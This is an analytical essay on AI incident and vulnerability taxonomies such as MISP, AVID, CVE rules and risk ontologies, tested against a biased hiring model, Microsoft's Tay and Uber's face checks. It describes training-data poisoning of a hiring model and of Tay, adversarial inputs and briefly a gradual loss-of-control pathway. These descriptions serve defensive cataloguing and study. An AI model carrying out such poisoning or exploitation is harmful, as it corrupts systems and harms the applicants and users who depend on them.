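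A framework for describing disinformation can borrow from computer security because disinformation campaigns and computer attacks have a similar structure. Suppose a group wants to keep people in one district from voting. It sets up websites that imitate local newspapers, publishes a false story that the polling stations have closed, and spreads it through accounts created under false names. An analyst can record the domain names and accounts as indicators, and the creation of fake accounts as a technique. Another organisation can check whether the same accounts are active elsewhere, and a social media platform can remove them. The report is worth sharing because the group may well reuse its methods at the next election.

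This worked because DISARM describes how people produce and spread disinformation. An analyst can apply it and block a fake newspaper without measuring how many voters believed the story or how far trust in elections fell, which are much harder to establish. For the same reason, DISARM fits poorly when nobody intends to deceive. If a chatbot falsely states that a polling station has closed and a resident repeats it, voters could be just as misinformed, but there is no campaign to describe.

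Another MISP taxonomy has more room for information about the public. The older "diamond model" describes an intrusion by four features, which are adversary, infrastructure, capability and victim. A version for influence operations, which MISP added in August 2022, keeps capabilities and infrastructure on a technical axis, puts the influencer and the audience on a socio-political axis, and places the narrative at the centre. An analyst can therefore record technical and social information in one report, such as an operation's websites and its audience's political grievances, although the model still starts with someone who is trying to influence others.

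MISP covers fraud in a similar way, through 123 entries from MITRE's Fight Fraud Framework. Criminals who clone voices or fake documents leave traces such as account numbers. Since fraud and manipulation make up a large share of recorded AI incidents, existing platforms can cover more AI-related social harms than their lack of an entry for discrimination suggests. DISARM is therefore a good precedent for adding other deliberate harms, but weak support for adding harms that come from ordinary business decisions.

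### Two reports on the hiring model

Filling in a report for each version of the hiring case shows where the difficulty lies.

| Part of the report | The recruiter's false ratings | Skew learned from past hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Description | A recruiter submitted false ratings to lower a rival agency's scores | The model gives qualified applicants from one group low scores |
| Failure-mode tag | Intentional, data poisoning | Unintentional, with no close match |
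| Bias tag | Optional | Historical bias |
| ATLAS cluster | Poisoning training data | Empty |
| PLOT4ai card | One on manipulated data | One on biased data |
| Adversary | The recruiter | Empty |
| Indicator | The account and address that sent the ratings | Empty |
| Detection rule | Alert when one account's ratings differ sharply from everyone else's | Empty |
| Response | Block the account, remove its ratings and restore an earlier model | Change the data, the model or the use of scores |

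Another employer can use the report on the false ratings within minutes. Its security team can search for the address, look for ratings that arrived in small batches and check whether anyone reviews ratings before retraining. Even a partial match would justify an investigation.

For the learned bias, the vocabularies supply a type of bias and some general advice, but nothing for the fields that recipients' software can act on. The analyst could enter the employer's name in the adversary field, but this would be worse than leaving it blank, because a recipient's rules might treat the employer, which meant no harm, as an attacker and block its email.

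An indicator might be possible if the company had bought the model. The analyst could record the product and version so that other customers could test their own copies, which would be useful because many employers can buy the same model. The record would be more like a notice about defective software than a warning about an attacker. If the company trained the model on its own records, nobody else has a copy, and other employers can learn only that they should examine their own hiring data.

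A detection rule is also possible, although not the kind that MISP usually carries. Suppose 50% of applicants in one group pass the model's screening and 30% in another. The second rate is 0.6 times the first, below the 0.8 threshold of the "four-fifths rule", a long-standing rule of thumb in American employment practice. A program can easily calculate this ratio from each applicant's group and result. However, security monitoring tools normally collect data on logins, files and network traffic, so the personnel department would have to run the rule. A low ratio would be a reason to investigate but would not prove that the model was unfair.

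As with ETSI's definition of a threat, neither report has an obvious place for the rejected applicants. In the poisoning case, the full set of technical fields can make the report look complete when it isn't. An analyst can mention the applicants in the description, but recipients can't reliably filter or count reports by what their descriptions say.

MISP could hold a better record, because its users can design templates that group several attributes. Employers could agree on a template with fields for the groups compared, the pass rates, the model version and the correction. The larger obstacle is that MISP communities consist mainly of security teams, and most of the people who could correct a hiring policy don't have an account.

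### Whether analysts use the AI labels

The release notes and galaxy list show that MISP offers AI vocabularies, but they are weak evidence of demand because MISP accepts a very wide range of material. Its galaxies include 5,953 firearms and a 40-entry framework on how busyness impairs strategic thinking, and its taxonomies cover doping substances and natural poisons. This openness helps small groups of specialists, who can publish a vocabulary without first proving wide demand. For the same reason, the presence of a bias vocabulary doesn't show that security teams have begun to investigate bias.

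An administrator has to enable a published taxonomy on each MISP server before analysts there can select its tags. For the taxonomy to be used, an analyst then has to attach a tag to a real event, and a recipient has to act on that tag. Most of this happens inside private communities, so outsiders can't see it.

The public figures concern earlier stages of adoption. In April 2025, MISP's taxonomy collection had 270 stars (bookmarks) and 139 forks (copies) on GitHub, which hosts its files. These counts indicate interest, but they cover the whole collection and predate the 2026 release. The OECD invites people who have used PLOT4ai to describe their experience, but its page had no examples as of January 2026. Teams may be using the cards without telling the OECD, particularly since PLOT4ai has its own website and printed decks. According to AVID's *Schema*, the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID)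 adapted MISP's format for its own taxonomy, but this doesn't show that it uses MISP's AI tags.

The European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, used DISARM to analyse 100 incidents for its first report on foreign information manipulation, in 2023. The AI vocabularies lack comparable evidence of an organisation applying their categories to real cases in its regular work and publishing the results.

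MISP communities could produce similar evidence with little effort. The software already counts tags, so a community could publish how many events carried each AI label and how many organisations had applied it, without revealing any event. Because an analyst can attach a tag that nobody reads, it would be even more informative to count the recipients' rules that contain the label.

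## Where one flat list of technical and social harms fails

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) originally had room for both versions of the hiring model. The recruiter's false ratings could go under security, and the skew learned from past hiring under ethics. AVID's *Introduction* describes the database as linking software flaws in the US National Vulnerability Database, attacks on AI in ATLAS, and incidents. AVID is therefore a useful example of what a shared list gains and loses.

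### An effect view and a lifecycle view

AVID's *Taxonomy Library* sets out a taxonomy with two views, each for a different user. The effect view is for auditors who want to know what a system could do wrong. It has three domains (security, ethics and performance), which divide into categories and subcategories with their own codes. The lifecycle view is for developers, and follows a standard sequence for data projects:

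1. Business understanding
2. Data understanding
3. Data preparation
4. Model development
5. Evaluation
6. Deployment

Crossing the three domains with the six stages gives a grid of 18 cells. An auditor can look up everything under ethics, and a developer can look up everything that goes wrong in data preparation.

AVID also separates vulnerabilities, which are general weaknesses, from reports, which are single occurrences of them. AVID's *Base Classes* ranks reports by how much quantitative evidence they contain. In the hiring case, one applicant's strange score would be an "issue", and a collection of such cases would be an "advisory". A comparison of pass rates between groups would be a "measurement", or a "detection" if the gap exceeded a set threshold.

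The taxonomy has levels and two dimensions, but each record stores its codes as a flat list. A curator attaches as many codes as seem relevant, and the record has no field for how one led to another.

### The record of Microsoft's Tay

AVID lists Microsoft's Tay, the Twitter chatbot that users taught abusive language in 2016, as vulnerability AVID-2022-V013, with four tags:

| View | Tag | What it refers to |
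|---|---|---|
| Effect, security | S0601 Ingest Poisoning | How users corrupted what the bot learned |
| Effect, ethics | E0101 Group Fairness | Harm that falls on particular groups |
| Effect, ethics | E0301 Toxicity | The abusive posts |
| Lifecycle | L06 Deployment | When it happened |

These tags cover more than most catalogues would. The ATLAS case study describes the attack, and the AI Incident Database record concentrates on the posts, while AVID's record covers both. A reader who knows the story can easily put the tags in order: users poisoned the bot's input, so it posted abuse, and the abuse was aimed at particular groups.

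"Group Fairness" usually refers to differences in how well a system treats different groups, so a reader who doesn't know the story might think Tay answered some users worse than others. The lifecycle tag is also less helpful to a developer than it looks. The failure appeared in deployment, but Microsoft could have prevented it earlier. In its apology, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, the company wrote that it had built filters, run user studies and stress-tested the bot before release. Those tests missed the attack, so "Evaluation" would be a reasonable tag too. So would "Data Preparation", because the bot learned from strangers' tweets.

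### Tay by entity, intent and timing

The MIT repository's causal facets describe the same event more precisely, but people who know the facts still code them differently. In the AI Incident Database, the machine-assigned MIT codes for Tay (*Incident 6*) list the entity as AI, the intent as unintentional, the timing as post-deployment and the subdomain as exposure to toxic content (1.2).

The ATLAS account suggests different codes, with human as the entity and intentional as the intent. PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning*, a copy of the ATLAS case study, names users of the forum 4chan as the actors and describes a coordinated attack. In its apology, Microsoft also blamed a coordinated attack, by people who "exploited a vulnerability in Tay".

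In a third account, Microsoft is the cause. A news report in the AI Incident Database quotes a critic, Mortensen, who said Microsoft chose Tay's riskier features. The company wanted Tay to be able to discuss current events, so it let the bot learn from that day's conversations, and nobody approved its posts before they went out. Microsoft made those choices before the release and did not want the result.

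| What the coder treats as the cause | Entity | Intent | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bot produced abusive posts | AI | Unintentional | Post-deployment |
| Users attacked the bot | Human | Intentional | Post-deployment |
| Microsoft let the bot learn from strangers | Human | Unintentional | Pre-deployment |
| All of these | Other | Other | Other |

The 28 news reports filed under the incident support all of these readings. In one headline, trolls turn Tay into a "genocidal maniac"; in another, the bot is "an Example of Bad Design"; a third mentions only that Microsoft deleted the bot's tweets. MIT coders follow the source's wording, so the code could depend on which headline they use.

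Naming the machine as the entity seems the weakest of the three readings, because it leaves out the people who set out to corrupt the bot. But it is defensible if "entity" means whatever produced the harmful output. A security team would want the second reading, because it explains why the abuse happened that day. A company designing its next chatbot would want the third, which explains why the abuse was possible at all.

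Human annotators had trouble with the case as well. An early version of CSET's scheme offered three types of AI failure, and the annotators selected all three for Tay. They also rated the bot's autonomy as "medium", meaning that a person oversees what the system does. According to the news report that quotes Mortensen, no person made the final decision on what Tay posted.

### What goes missing when the tags sit side by side

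On AVID's record, the poisoning, the abusive posts and the time of the failure all look like the same kind of item. If a company running a bot like Tay used the tags to divide up the work, the security team would get "Ingest Poisoning" and the content team would get "Toxicity". The content team might block a list of banned words and close its item, but the bot would still be learning from the attackers, who could switch to insults that weren't on the list. If the record had shown that the poisoning caused the toxicity, both teams would probably have started with what the bot learns from.

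A flat list also makes counts misleading. Tay is one event, but it adds one tag to the security total and two to the ethics total. Ten similar records would produce 10 security tags and 20 ethics tags, and a reader could conclude that ethical failures are twice as common as attacks. Totals also depend on the unit counted. The AI Incident Database lists Tay as one incident, with 28 news reports. Merging that database with AVID and ATLAS without removing duplicates would count Tay three times.

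AVID also contains duplicates. Tuovinen and Halunen, in *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?*, examined the database when it had fewer than 50 entries. They found identical text listed once as a vulnerability and once as a report, and many "vulnerabilities" that described a single example.

Better rules for what counts as one entry could prevent much of this. CVE, the public register of software flaws, has such rules. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), two flaws normally get separate numbers if someone could fix each without fixing the other, and a flaw that depends fully on another shares its number. By that rule, Tay's poisoning and its abusive posts would be one entry, because the posts would have stopped if the bot had stopped learning from its attackers. The rule is less helpful for the hiring model. The vendor can fix the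 skewed scores and the employer can change its cut-off score, so there would be two entries for the same rejected applicants. Both entries would be useful for planning repairs, but adding them together would overstate the harm.

Slow social change is hard to record in a catalogue. AVID's records have fields for a developer, a deployer and an affected product or model. Suppose 200 employers use a dozen hiring models, each slightly skewed against one group, and that group's share of jobs in an industry falls from 30% to 25% over ten years. Each model's skew might be too small to report, and the fall can't be traced to a single developer or date. An analyst could enter it as "inequality", but most of the entry's fields would be empty.

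Slowness is only part of the difficulty, as CVE shows. The CVE Program accepts that "sociotechnical and other changes over time" can create new vulnerabilities. Its examples are old encryption methods that faster computers have made easy to break, and unencrypted protocols that people no longer consider acceptable. Those changes also took years, but unlike the decline in the group's share of jobs, each led to a weakness that someone could find in a particular product.

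A mixed list also has no natural order of severity. Imagine three entries:

- A server flaw exposes 1,000 passwords.
- A hiring model wrongly rejects 1,000 applicants.
- Chatbots gradually make people less willing to trust the news.

Suppose a flat list includes a password theft and a round of job losses that affect the same number of people. An analyst could rank them only by deciding how many stolen passwords are as bad as a lost job. The list may also include a harm for which nobody knows how many people to count.

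Technical severity scales avoid the question by covering only one kind of harm. Microsoft (2023) rates attacks that manipulate a model's replies partly by who is affected. A manipulated reply is out of scope if only the attacker sees it, and gets a higher rating if other users see it or it affects decisions about them. The attack on Tay would have rated as fairly serious, since anyone on Twitter could read the posts. The scale has no rating for harm caused by a hiring model that nobody manipulated.

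People can rank unlike harms, as the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues did when they rated all 24 MIT subdomains on one scale. But they were judging broad categories, and their ratings combined evidence with values. An analyst who sorts a catalogue by a single severity number can't separate the two.

The most serious flaw of a flat list is that it doesn't record which fault causes which harm. For example, one chatbot might be polite until attackers feed it slurs. Another might have used slurs since its original training, and attackers might later poison it so that it recommends their product. Both would be tagged "Ingest Poisoning" and "Toxicity". Removing the poisoned data would stop the first chatbot's slurs but not the second's, and the tags would not show this difference.

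Purely technical tags have the same problem. An older record, AVID (2023), concerns a Microsoft exercise in which an automated system kept altering an image until a model misclassified it. The record is tagged as both an information leak and an adversarial example, meaning an input designed to fool a model. The tags don't show whether a leak helped the testers design the image or was a separate finding. Security specialists have a similar complaint about CVE. At a forum held by the CVE Program (2026) in July, Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys said entries should better record how attackers combine several weaknesses. Two flaws with modest ratings can be dangerous together, and a list that treats them separately will rank both too low.

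### 648 combinations

Facets can reduce some of these problems. With three levels each for entity, intent and timing, and 24 subdomains, the MIT repository allows this many combinations:

3 × 3 × 3 × 24 = 27 × 24 = 648

A coder needs to learn only 33 terms (3 + 3 + 3 + 24) to describe any of these 648 combinations. A flat list that made the same distinctions would need a separate entry for each one, such as "toxic content caused intentionally by humans after deployment" and "toxic content caused unintentionally by AI after deployment". Each added facet widens the gap between the number of terms and the number of combinations. Adding a facet for who was harmed, with four levels, would raise the number of terms to 37 and the number of combinations to 2,592.

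In practice, a flat list would need fewer than 648 entries. Each causal facet includes an "Other" level, and without it there are only 2 × 2 × 2 × 24 = 192 combinations. Many combinations would also be empty or very rare. The repository has 1,480 risks with causal codes, so even if all of them also had a subdomain, the average would be just over two for each of the 648 combinations. A flat list could reasonably include only the combinations that had come up. But different contributors would then choose different names, and "poisoned chatbot insults users" and "abusive output after data attack" could end up as separate entries for one problem.

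Facets also keep part of the link between cause and harm. If a coder treats the Tay incident as an attack, its codes are human, intentional, post-deployment and toxic content. Together they show that somebody deliberately caused the abusive output, which a reader has to infer from AVID's tags. They don't show how the attack was done, so poisoning the bot's learning and tricking it with a single message would get the same four codes, although they need different fixes.

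### AVID's 2026 rebuild

Majumdar's *What's New in AVID* has since announced 277 new reports and a narrower scope. AVID used to cover all machine learning, but new entries cover only general-purpose AI, which includes chatbots, agents, developer tools and the applications people build with them. Older records such as Tay's remain as "legacy" entries. The skewed hiring model, which only scores job applications, would now qualify only if the company had built it on a general-purpose model.

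The maintainers also stopped adding vulnerability entries. They now file everything new as a report because, as Majumdar explains, the field has not yet agreed on what an AI vulnerability is. This avoids the inconsistent labels that Tuovinen and Halunen found. But vulnerability entries were meant to group several occurrences of one weakness. If thirty people now report the same weakness, a reader may find it harder to tell that the reports belong together.

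The third change is to the taxonomy, which used to classify every record by security, ethics and performance. That scheme is now one of several in a library, so a user can apply ATLAS techniques, standard severity scores or a company's own categories to the same records. Majumdar argues that no single taxonomy can cover everything that might go wrong, and that security, policy and engineering teams think in different categories.

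The library lets a bank and a hospital share evidence without first agreeing on categories. But when a record has tags from four taxonomies, a reader still can't tell which tag describes the cause of another.

Most of the new material is technical. The sources Majumdar lists are mainly published software flaws and the results of automated attacks on language models, along with some failures reported by companies. One recent AVID entry describes an ordinary 2021 flaw in a Microsoft toolkit that let an attacker run code remotely. It qualifies because developers use the toolkit to build chatbots. Such entries are useful to anyone who runs the software, but if a catalogue grows mainly in this way, a shrinking share of it will cover discrimination, even if its taxonomy still has an ethics domain.

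### Whether bias is a vulnerability

The definition that AVID's maintainers are waiting for is disputed, and bias is one of the hardest cases. The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that, when exploited, harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. These three traditional aims of computer security mean keeping data secret, correct and accessible. The definition also covers conditions that let someone violate a security policy. The program's rules advise against treating behaviour as a vulnerability if it has no security impact.

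The recruiter's false ratings might meet this definition, since the recruiter exploited a missing check and corrupted the model. The skew that the model learned from past hiring doesn't meet it, because nobody exploited anything. The skew may violate the law and the company's equality policy, but neither is a security policy.

Under the CVE rules, the organisations that assign CVE numbers should also normally accept a supplier's own judgement that its product has a vulnerability. A supplier could try to register bias in its own hiring model, but it would have little reason to, and the rule on security impact would count against the attempt. These organisations should not assign numbers to vulnerabilities in products that were never publicly available, so if the company built the model for its own use, even the poisoned version would normally not get a number.

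NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* gives the strongest argument for a narrow definition. NVIDIA treats bias, memorised data and the ability of odd inputs to fool a model as statistical behaviours that application developers have to manage. It compares attacks on models to extracting data from a database with crafted queries, where the database works as designed and the fault is in the application that passes on the queries. NVIDIA also asks whether a CVE number would help anyone find and fix a specific problem. An entry recording only that a model can be biased gives a security team nothing to do, because this is true of models in general.

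NVIDIA allows one possible exception. It covers models in which an attacker has planted a hidden behaviour by poisoning the training data, because users can identify the affected file and stop using it. Under this argument, if a poisoned hiring model and an unpoisoned one rejected the same applicants for the same reason, only the poisoned model could be given a catalogue number.

NVIDIA publishes AI models, so it benefits if fewer flaws count against models. Its point about usefulness is still sound for bias in general, but it is weaker for a specific finding, such as a gap in pass rates in one product version, because customers could test for that as they would for a software flaw.

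Other companies make similar distinctions. OpenAI (2025) assigns CVE numbers to flaws that could compromise its systems, software or data. It excludes what its models say or do, such as false statements and replies that get around its rules, and asks people to report those through separate channels. Microsoft bases its guide for sorting AI security problems on the failure modes it described with Harvard researchers, but leaves out the unintentional ones.

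In January 2025, the CVE programme's AI working group asked its members which cases deserved a CVE number and got "surprisingly mixed results", according to minutes of the CVE Board (2025). By October the group had a draft playbook, and it told the Board that most problems arise in applications of AI and not in the models. Under the rules that took effect in August 2026, a product's use of AI can't be the only reason for granting or refusing a number. The rules also require the programme to consider changes if people come to agree about a "vulnerability-like" issue, so the definition of a vulnerability could still widen.

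Tuovinen and Halunen, who study both security and ethics, also limited their search to deliberate attacks. Each attack had to exploit a weakness in the AI part of a system and cause proven harm in the real world. They searched six databases in November 2023 and found only six incidents that met every condition, including Tay, and another 27 that met most of them. The two general cybersecurity databases in the search produced none. They suggest that such attacks may still have been rare, that victims may not have disclosed them, or that the search terms may have missed some. The search is now three years old, so it is weak evidence of how common attacks are today.

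Their work also weakens the idea that a vulnerability is a fixed property of a model, because whether anyone can exploit a failure depends on how people use the system. For example, if a recruitment agency worked out that the skewed hiring model favours phrases common in one group's applications, it could rewrite its clients' applications to match. The skew would then be exploitable as well as unfair, although the model had not changed.

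Exploiting a weakness isn't always wrong, either. Tuovinen and Halunen discuss people who wear specially printed glasses or stickers to confuse facial recognition, and artists who subtly poison their own images so that AI developers can't profit from copying them. The system's operator would call each an attack, but the person doing it might call it protecting their privacy or property. Cataloguers who record only the vulnerability implicitly adopt the operator's view.

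### Reporting "flaws" instead

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, accept that many reports of bias fall outside the definition of a vulnerability. They avoid the dispute by proposing a parallel system for "flaws", which they define as unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope. A vendor would have to publish what its system is for, how well it should perform and which problems it doesn't plan to fix. Anyone could then report behaviour that doesn't match what the vendor published.

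A report on the hiring model would go through these steps:

1. An applicants' group submits a set of applications and the scores they received, and argues that the scores contradict the vendor's claim of equal treatment.
2. The vendor checks that the model really gives those scores.
3. The vendor decides whether the result breaks its stated intent. It can object that the sample is unrepresentative.
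4. If the vendor rejects the report, the group can appeal to an independent panel, which can examine confidential data from the vendor.

The panel matters because a claim of bias is statistical. One wrong score proves very little, since any model is expected to make some mistakes. A critic could choose unusual examples to make a fair model look bad, and a vendor could dismiss a sound complaint by citing data that nobody else can see. Cattell and colleagues note that neither AVID nor the AI Incident Database gives vendors a way to reply to an entry or coordinates its disclosure with them.

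The proposal's weakness is that the vendor writes the promises. A vendor that says nothing about fairness has much less to answer for than one that claims its hiring model is free of demographic bias. Cattell and colleagues partly address this with a "common use" clause, under which hiring becomes part of a general-purpose model's scope if enough customers use it for that, even if the vendor never mentioned it. The panel could also recommend publishing a harmful problem that falls outside the scope. But the proposal doesn't set the threshold for common use, and vendors would have to agree to take part.

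The definitions lead to different results for the two versions of the hiring model:

| Scheme | The recruiter's false ratings | Skew learned from past hiring |
|---|---|---|
| CVE Program | Possibly, if the product is public | No |
| NVIDIA | Possibly, as deliberate poisoning | No, a statistical behaviour |
| Tuovinen and Halunen's criteria | Yes, if harm is proven | No, because there is no intruder |
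| AVID's original scheme | Yes | Yes |
| Cattell and colleagues' "flaw" | Yes, if the scores break the stated intent | Yes, on the same condition |

Calling the learned skew a flaw seems better than broadening "vulnerability" to include it. Security teams can keep using "vulnerability" as a signal to look for an attacker, and the applicants' group gets a procedure that doesn't require finding an attacker.

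### The case for a flat list

A flat list is still often the right tool for a first review. A team about to release a chatbot can go through AVID's categories and check whether each one applies. The team can notice that it hasn't tested for poisoning or toxicity without knowing how the first leads to the second. A checklist only has to keep people from forgetting something, and a long diagram of causes could easily be worse at that because fewer people would read it.

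Lists are also easy to share and extend. A contributor can add a taxonomy to AVID's library by submitting one small file. Contributors don't have to agree on what causes each harm, which is still unknown for many AI harms. Tags let the curators of Tay's record publish what they knew without first choosing the trolls, the bot or Microsoft as the single cause.

CVE's history supports starting with something simple. It began in 1999 as a way to give each flaw one name. Cattell and colleagues point out that the standard product names, the catalogue of underlying weaknesses and the severity scores that now accompany it were formally established only in the mid-2000s. At the July 2026 forum, Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security still described CVE as a naming system, and Ray Carney of the security company Tenable said that a CVE record shows that a vulnerability exists but not whether to fix it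 first. Companies get the other information they need from other sources and link it by CVE number.

Every CVE entry is meant to describe a weakness in a product, so it was fairly easy to add a severity score or a product name later. AVID's early entries were more mixed. Tuovinen and Halunen found one entry about ChatGPT failing to follow instructions on word choice, and another about a fake video of Ukraine's president, in which the AI arguably worked as its user intended. A severity score or a field for the affected product would mean something different in each.

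The best argument for a mixed list is that engineers are more likely to see the social harms. If social harms have their own catalogue, a company can give it to an ethics team that no engineer consults. AVID presented its first version as a common foundation for engineering, product and policy teams. A security analyst who opens the Tay record to learn about poisoning also sees "Group Fairness" and "Toxicity", and might ask who was hurt. The same analyst would get a good account of the attack from the ATLAS case study, but would have much less reason to ask about the people harmed.

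That benefit is plausible, but it depends on the list having entries on social harms. AVID's new sources mostly supply software flaws and attack results, so someone would have to find cases of discrimination and add them by hand.

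## Structures that connect technical causes to social harms

Four structures keep at least part of the link between fault and harm that a flat list loses.

| Structure | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk | The categories of two or more taxonomies | A table of which categories correspond |
| Ontology | A description of a system, its users and its risks | Statements with labelled links, such as "this fault has this consequence" |
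| Pathway model | A scenario for one risk | A chain of steps from a property of the system to a harm |
| Loss map | Threats, with estimates of their frequency and cost | An estimate of what a firm could lose |

Uber's identity check for drivers is a good test case for these structures. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber used facial recognition to check that only the registered driver was using an account. If the software failed to recognise a driver twice in a row, the driver lost their contract and their driver and vehicle licences. Reports of unfair dismissals followed, particularly among drivers from ethnic minorities or vulnerable groups.

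### Crosswalks

Crosswalks require the least work of the four structures. A company that has already sorted its risks under one taxonomy can use a crosswalk to find guidance written for another. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) presents IBM's catalogue of AI risks, which includes links to other taxonomies. Its entry for hallucination lists two related risks: NIST's "Confabulation", which is a model's error, and "Overreliance", which is a user's error and comes from an early version of OWASP's list for language models. Both links are reasonable, because when a lawyer files citations that a model invented, the model has confabulated and the lawyer has relied on it too much.

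Using the links to convert records can introduce errors. Suppose a company has filed 100 incidents under OWASP's "Overreliance". In 60, people trusted invented facts, and in the other 40 they trusted something else, such as a miscalculated score. A program that followed the links from overreliance to hallucination to confabulation would file all 100 under confabulation. Forty records would then describe a fault that never occurred, and none would show that a person had failed to check. Converting them back wouldn't help much, because any confabulations that users had caught in time would also be filed as overreliance.

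This is the general weakness of a many-to-many mapping, in which one category can match several others. The right match depends on the facts of each case, which the category code doesn't contain. Labelling the links reduces the danger. Bagehorn and colleagues store their links in a standard format that gives each one a meaning, so a program can treat "related" differently from "identical". But the program still can't work out from the label which 40 incidents to leave out.

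Crosswalks also work badly between taxonomies that sort by different principles. Galdon Clavell and colleagues point out that IBM's catalogue follows the stages of a system's operation, such as input and output, while regulators organise by domain of harm. Uber's failed face match would be an output problem in IBM's catalogue, and the dismissal might be employment discrimination in a regulator's taxonomy. A crosswalk could pair the two categories without explaining how the failed match led to the dismissal.

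*GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automated policy analysis, maps its own categories to those of the MIT repository. Its categories describe how governance failed, for example when a regulator could see a problem but had no authority to act. The paper argues that the MIT categories name a harm or its cause, but don't identify where someone would have to intervene to stop the cause from leading to the harm.

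### Ontologies

An ontology can record links between technical causes and social harms because it defines what each link means. The main public example is the Data Privacy Vocabulary (DPV), a set of machine-readable terms from the Data Privacy Vocabularies and Controls Community Group. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's main standards body, hosts the group, but DPV is not a W3C standard. DPV began with personal data and now has extensions for other subjects. The group's *Risk Extension* adds detail for risk assessments. The AI extension, which Golpayegani and Pandit (2026) describe in *AI Technology Concepts*, groups AI risks under data, models, systems, users, bias and security attacks.

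Much of the AI material comes from two earlier works by Golpayegani and colleagues, both designed around the EU's AI Act. The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) has 56 types of thing and 61 relations between them. The Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR) adds 402 more specific terms. In AIRO's terms, an assessor could describe the Uber case roughly like this:

- Poor recognition of some faces is a *risk source* for wrongly rejecting genuine drivers.
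- The rejections have a *consequence*, which is that Uber ends drivers' contracts.
- The lost contracts have an *impact*, which is that drivers lose their income.
- A review by a member of staff is a *control* on the consequence.

Golpayegani and colleagues separate consequences from impacts so that a focus on the organisation's objectives doesn't hide the effect on people. A consequence is the direct outcome of a risk, and an impact is what that outcome does to individuals, groups, society or the environment. If an assessor records that Uber lost drivers but leaves the impact blank, a program can detect the gap. It could not detect that a flat list of tags omitted the drivers.

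With DPV, assessors also don't have to decide whether bias is technical or social. The same concept can be a risk source in one scenario and a consequence in another, so they record the role it played in each case. However, two assessors can describe the same event with different links. Golpayegani and colleagues used software to check that their ontologies were logically consistent, but such checks can't show whether an assessor has identified the real cause. The team also deliberately left some relations open to any type of thing, which makes the ontology easier to adapt but makes it harder for software to detect mistakes.

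VAIR is much more detailed about causes than about effects. It has 44 risk sources and 20 controls, but only four consequences, five impacts and seven broad areas of impact. An assessor can therefore specify what went wrong in the data, but has to describe the harm to a driver in very general terms.

IBM's open-source tools, Risk Atlas Nexus, also link risks to responses. A user describes a planned system, and a language model picks out the relevant risks. The tools can then suggest detectors, which are programs that run alongside the system and look for problems such as social bias or hostile prompts. They can also recommend actions from NIST's framework, which are changes to how an organisation works.

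Galdon Clavell and colleagues consider IBM's catalogue one of the most serious published frameworks, but they think it relies too much on automated detection. In their experience as auditors, many failures start in governance and processes that need human judgement. Auditors stand to benefit from this view, but the Uber case supports it. Automated detection might flag an uncertain face match, but people would have to question a rule that ends a driver's contract after two such matches.

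### Pathway models

A pathway model follows a scenario step by step. *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification*, from the PRA for AI project, helps assessors find such scenarios. The project adapts probabilistic risk assessment, a method engineers use for complex systems such as nuclear plants. The taxonomy divides an AI system's properties, which it calls "source aspects", into capabilities, domain knowledge and affordances (the ways the system can interact with its surroundings). Its "terminal aspects" are individuals, society and the natural world, where harm finally occurs.

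Assessors can start with the technology or with what it might harm. In the Uber case, they could ask who would suffer if the system misinterpreted camera images, or what might take away a driver's economic opportunities. The second approach seems more likely to uncover the two-failures rule, because the rule isn't a property of the software. The taxonomy has five levels, but the project's web page fills in only the top three. It doesn't yet include specific hazards, so for now the taxonomy can help assessors look for pathways but doesn't list them.

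Chin (2025) models pathways for six risks in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*. Each pathway has a hazard, an event that turns the hazard into harm, and a consequence. Four of the pathways show how well this form fits different kinds of risk.

| Risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack | A model that can help make such weapons | Someone releases a harmful agent | Mass injury and death |
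| Gradual loss of control | AI with general capabilities | AI displaces human labour | People lose autonomy |
| Environmental harm | Energy-intensive data centres | Growing use of carbon-intensive energy | Damage to the environment |
| Geopolitical conflict | Unstable relations between countries | Almost anything | War |

Chin uses the chains to find places to intervene. Developers could reduce the biological capabilities of a design tool, and health authorities could prepare to limit a pandemic. For gradual loss of control, few people would want to remove the hazard, because general capabilities make AI useful. Most interventions would have to come later in the chain, in how society adopts AI and how people without jobs meet their needs.

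A chain suits an attack better than a slow change. Chin acknowledges that no single event triggers environmental harm, and that almost any incident could set off a geopolitical conflict. A chain can still show how the parts of a slow harm are connected, but not when to act.

Chin also describes each risk along seven dimensions. Intent and entity resemble facets in the MIT repository. The other five are:

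- **Competency:** whether the AI causes harm by succeeding at something or by failing
- **Polarity:** whether one agent is involved or several
- **Linearity:** whether the harm follows a direct path or involves feedback and cascades
- **Reach:** whether the harm stays mainly with those involved or spills over to others
- **Order:** whether the harm is a direct effect or a result of earlier effects

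Each value points to possible measures, such as checking customers' identities for intentional harm or doing an impact assessment for harm that spills over to third parties. The choice of value therefore matters, and some of Chin's choices are questionable. Chin treats competency and order as variable when discussing gradual loss of control, but lists them as "competent" and "first-order" in the summary table. Chin also codes weapons of mass destruction as having an internal reach, although a pandemic would kill many people who had nothing to do with the model or the attacker. An assessor who relied on that code could skip the impact assessment.

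Each pathway covers only one scenario, and Chin gives no probabilities. The chains can show where a control might go, but not which control would prevent the most harm.

### A worked chain: from a failed face match to lost work

The chain below applies this method to Uber's identity check. The controls are suggestions, and Uber may have had versions of some of them.

| Step | What happens | Control that could break the chain | Who could apply it |
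|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical fault | The software recognises some groups' faces less reliably | Compare error rates between groups before launch | Software developer |
| 2. Error | It fails to recognise a genuine driver | Offer another way to prove identity | Uber |
| 3. Decision | A second failure counts as proof of account sharing | Have a trained person review the evidence | Uber |
| 4. Consequence | The driver loses the contract | Delay the dismissal until an appeal is over | Uber |
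| 5. Individual harm | The driver loses their licences and income | Check independently before revoking a licence | Licensing authority |
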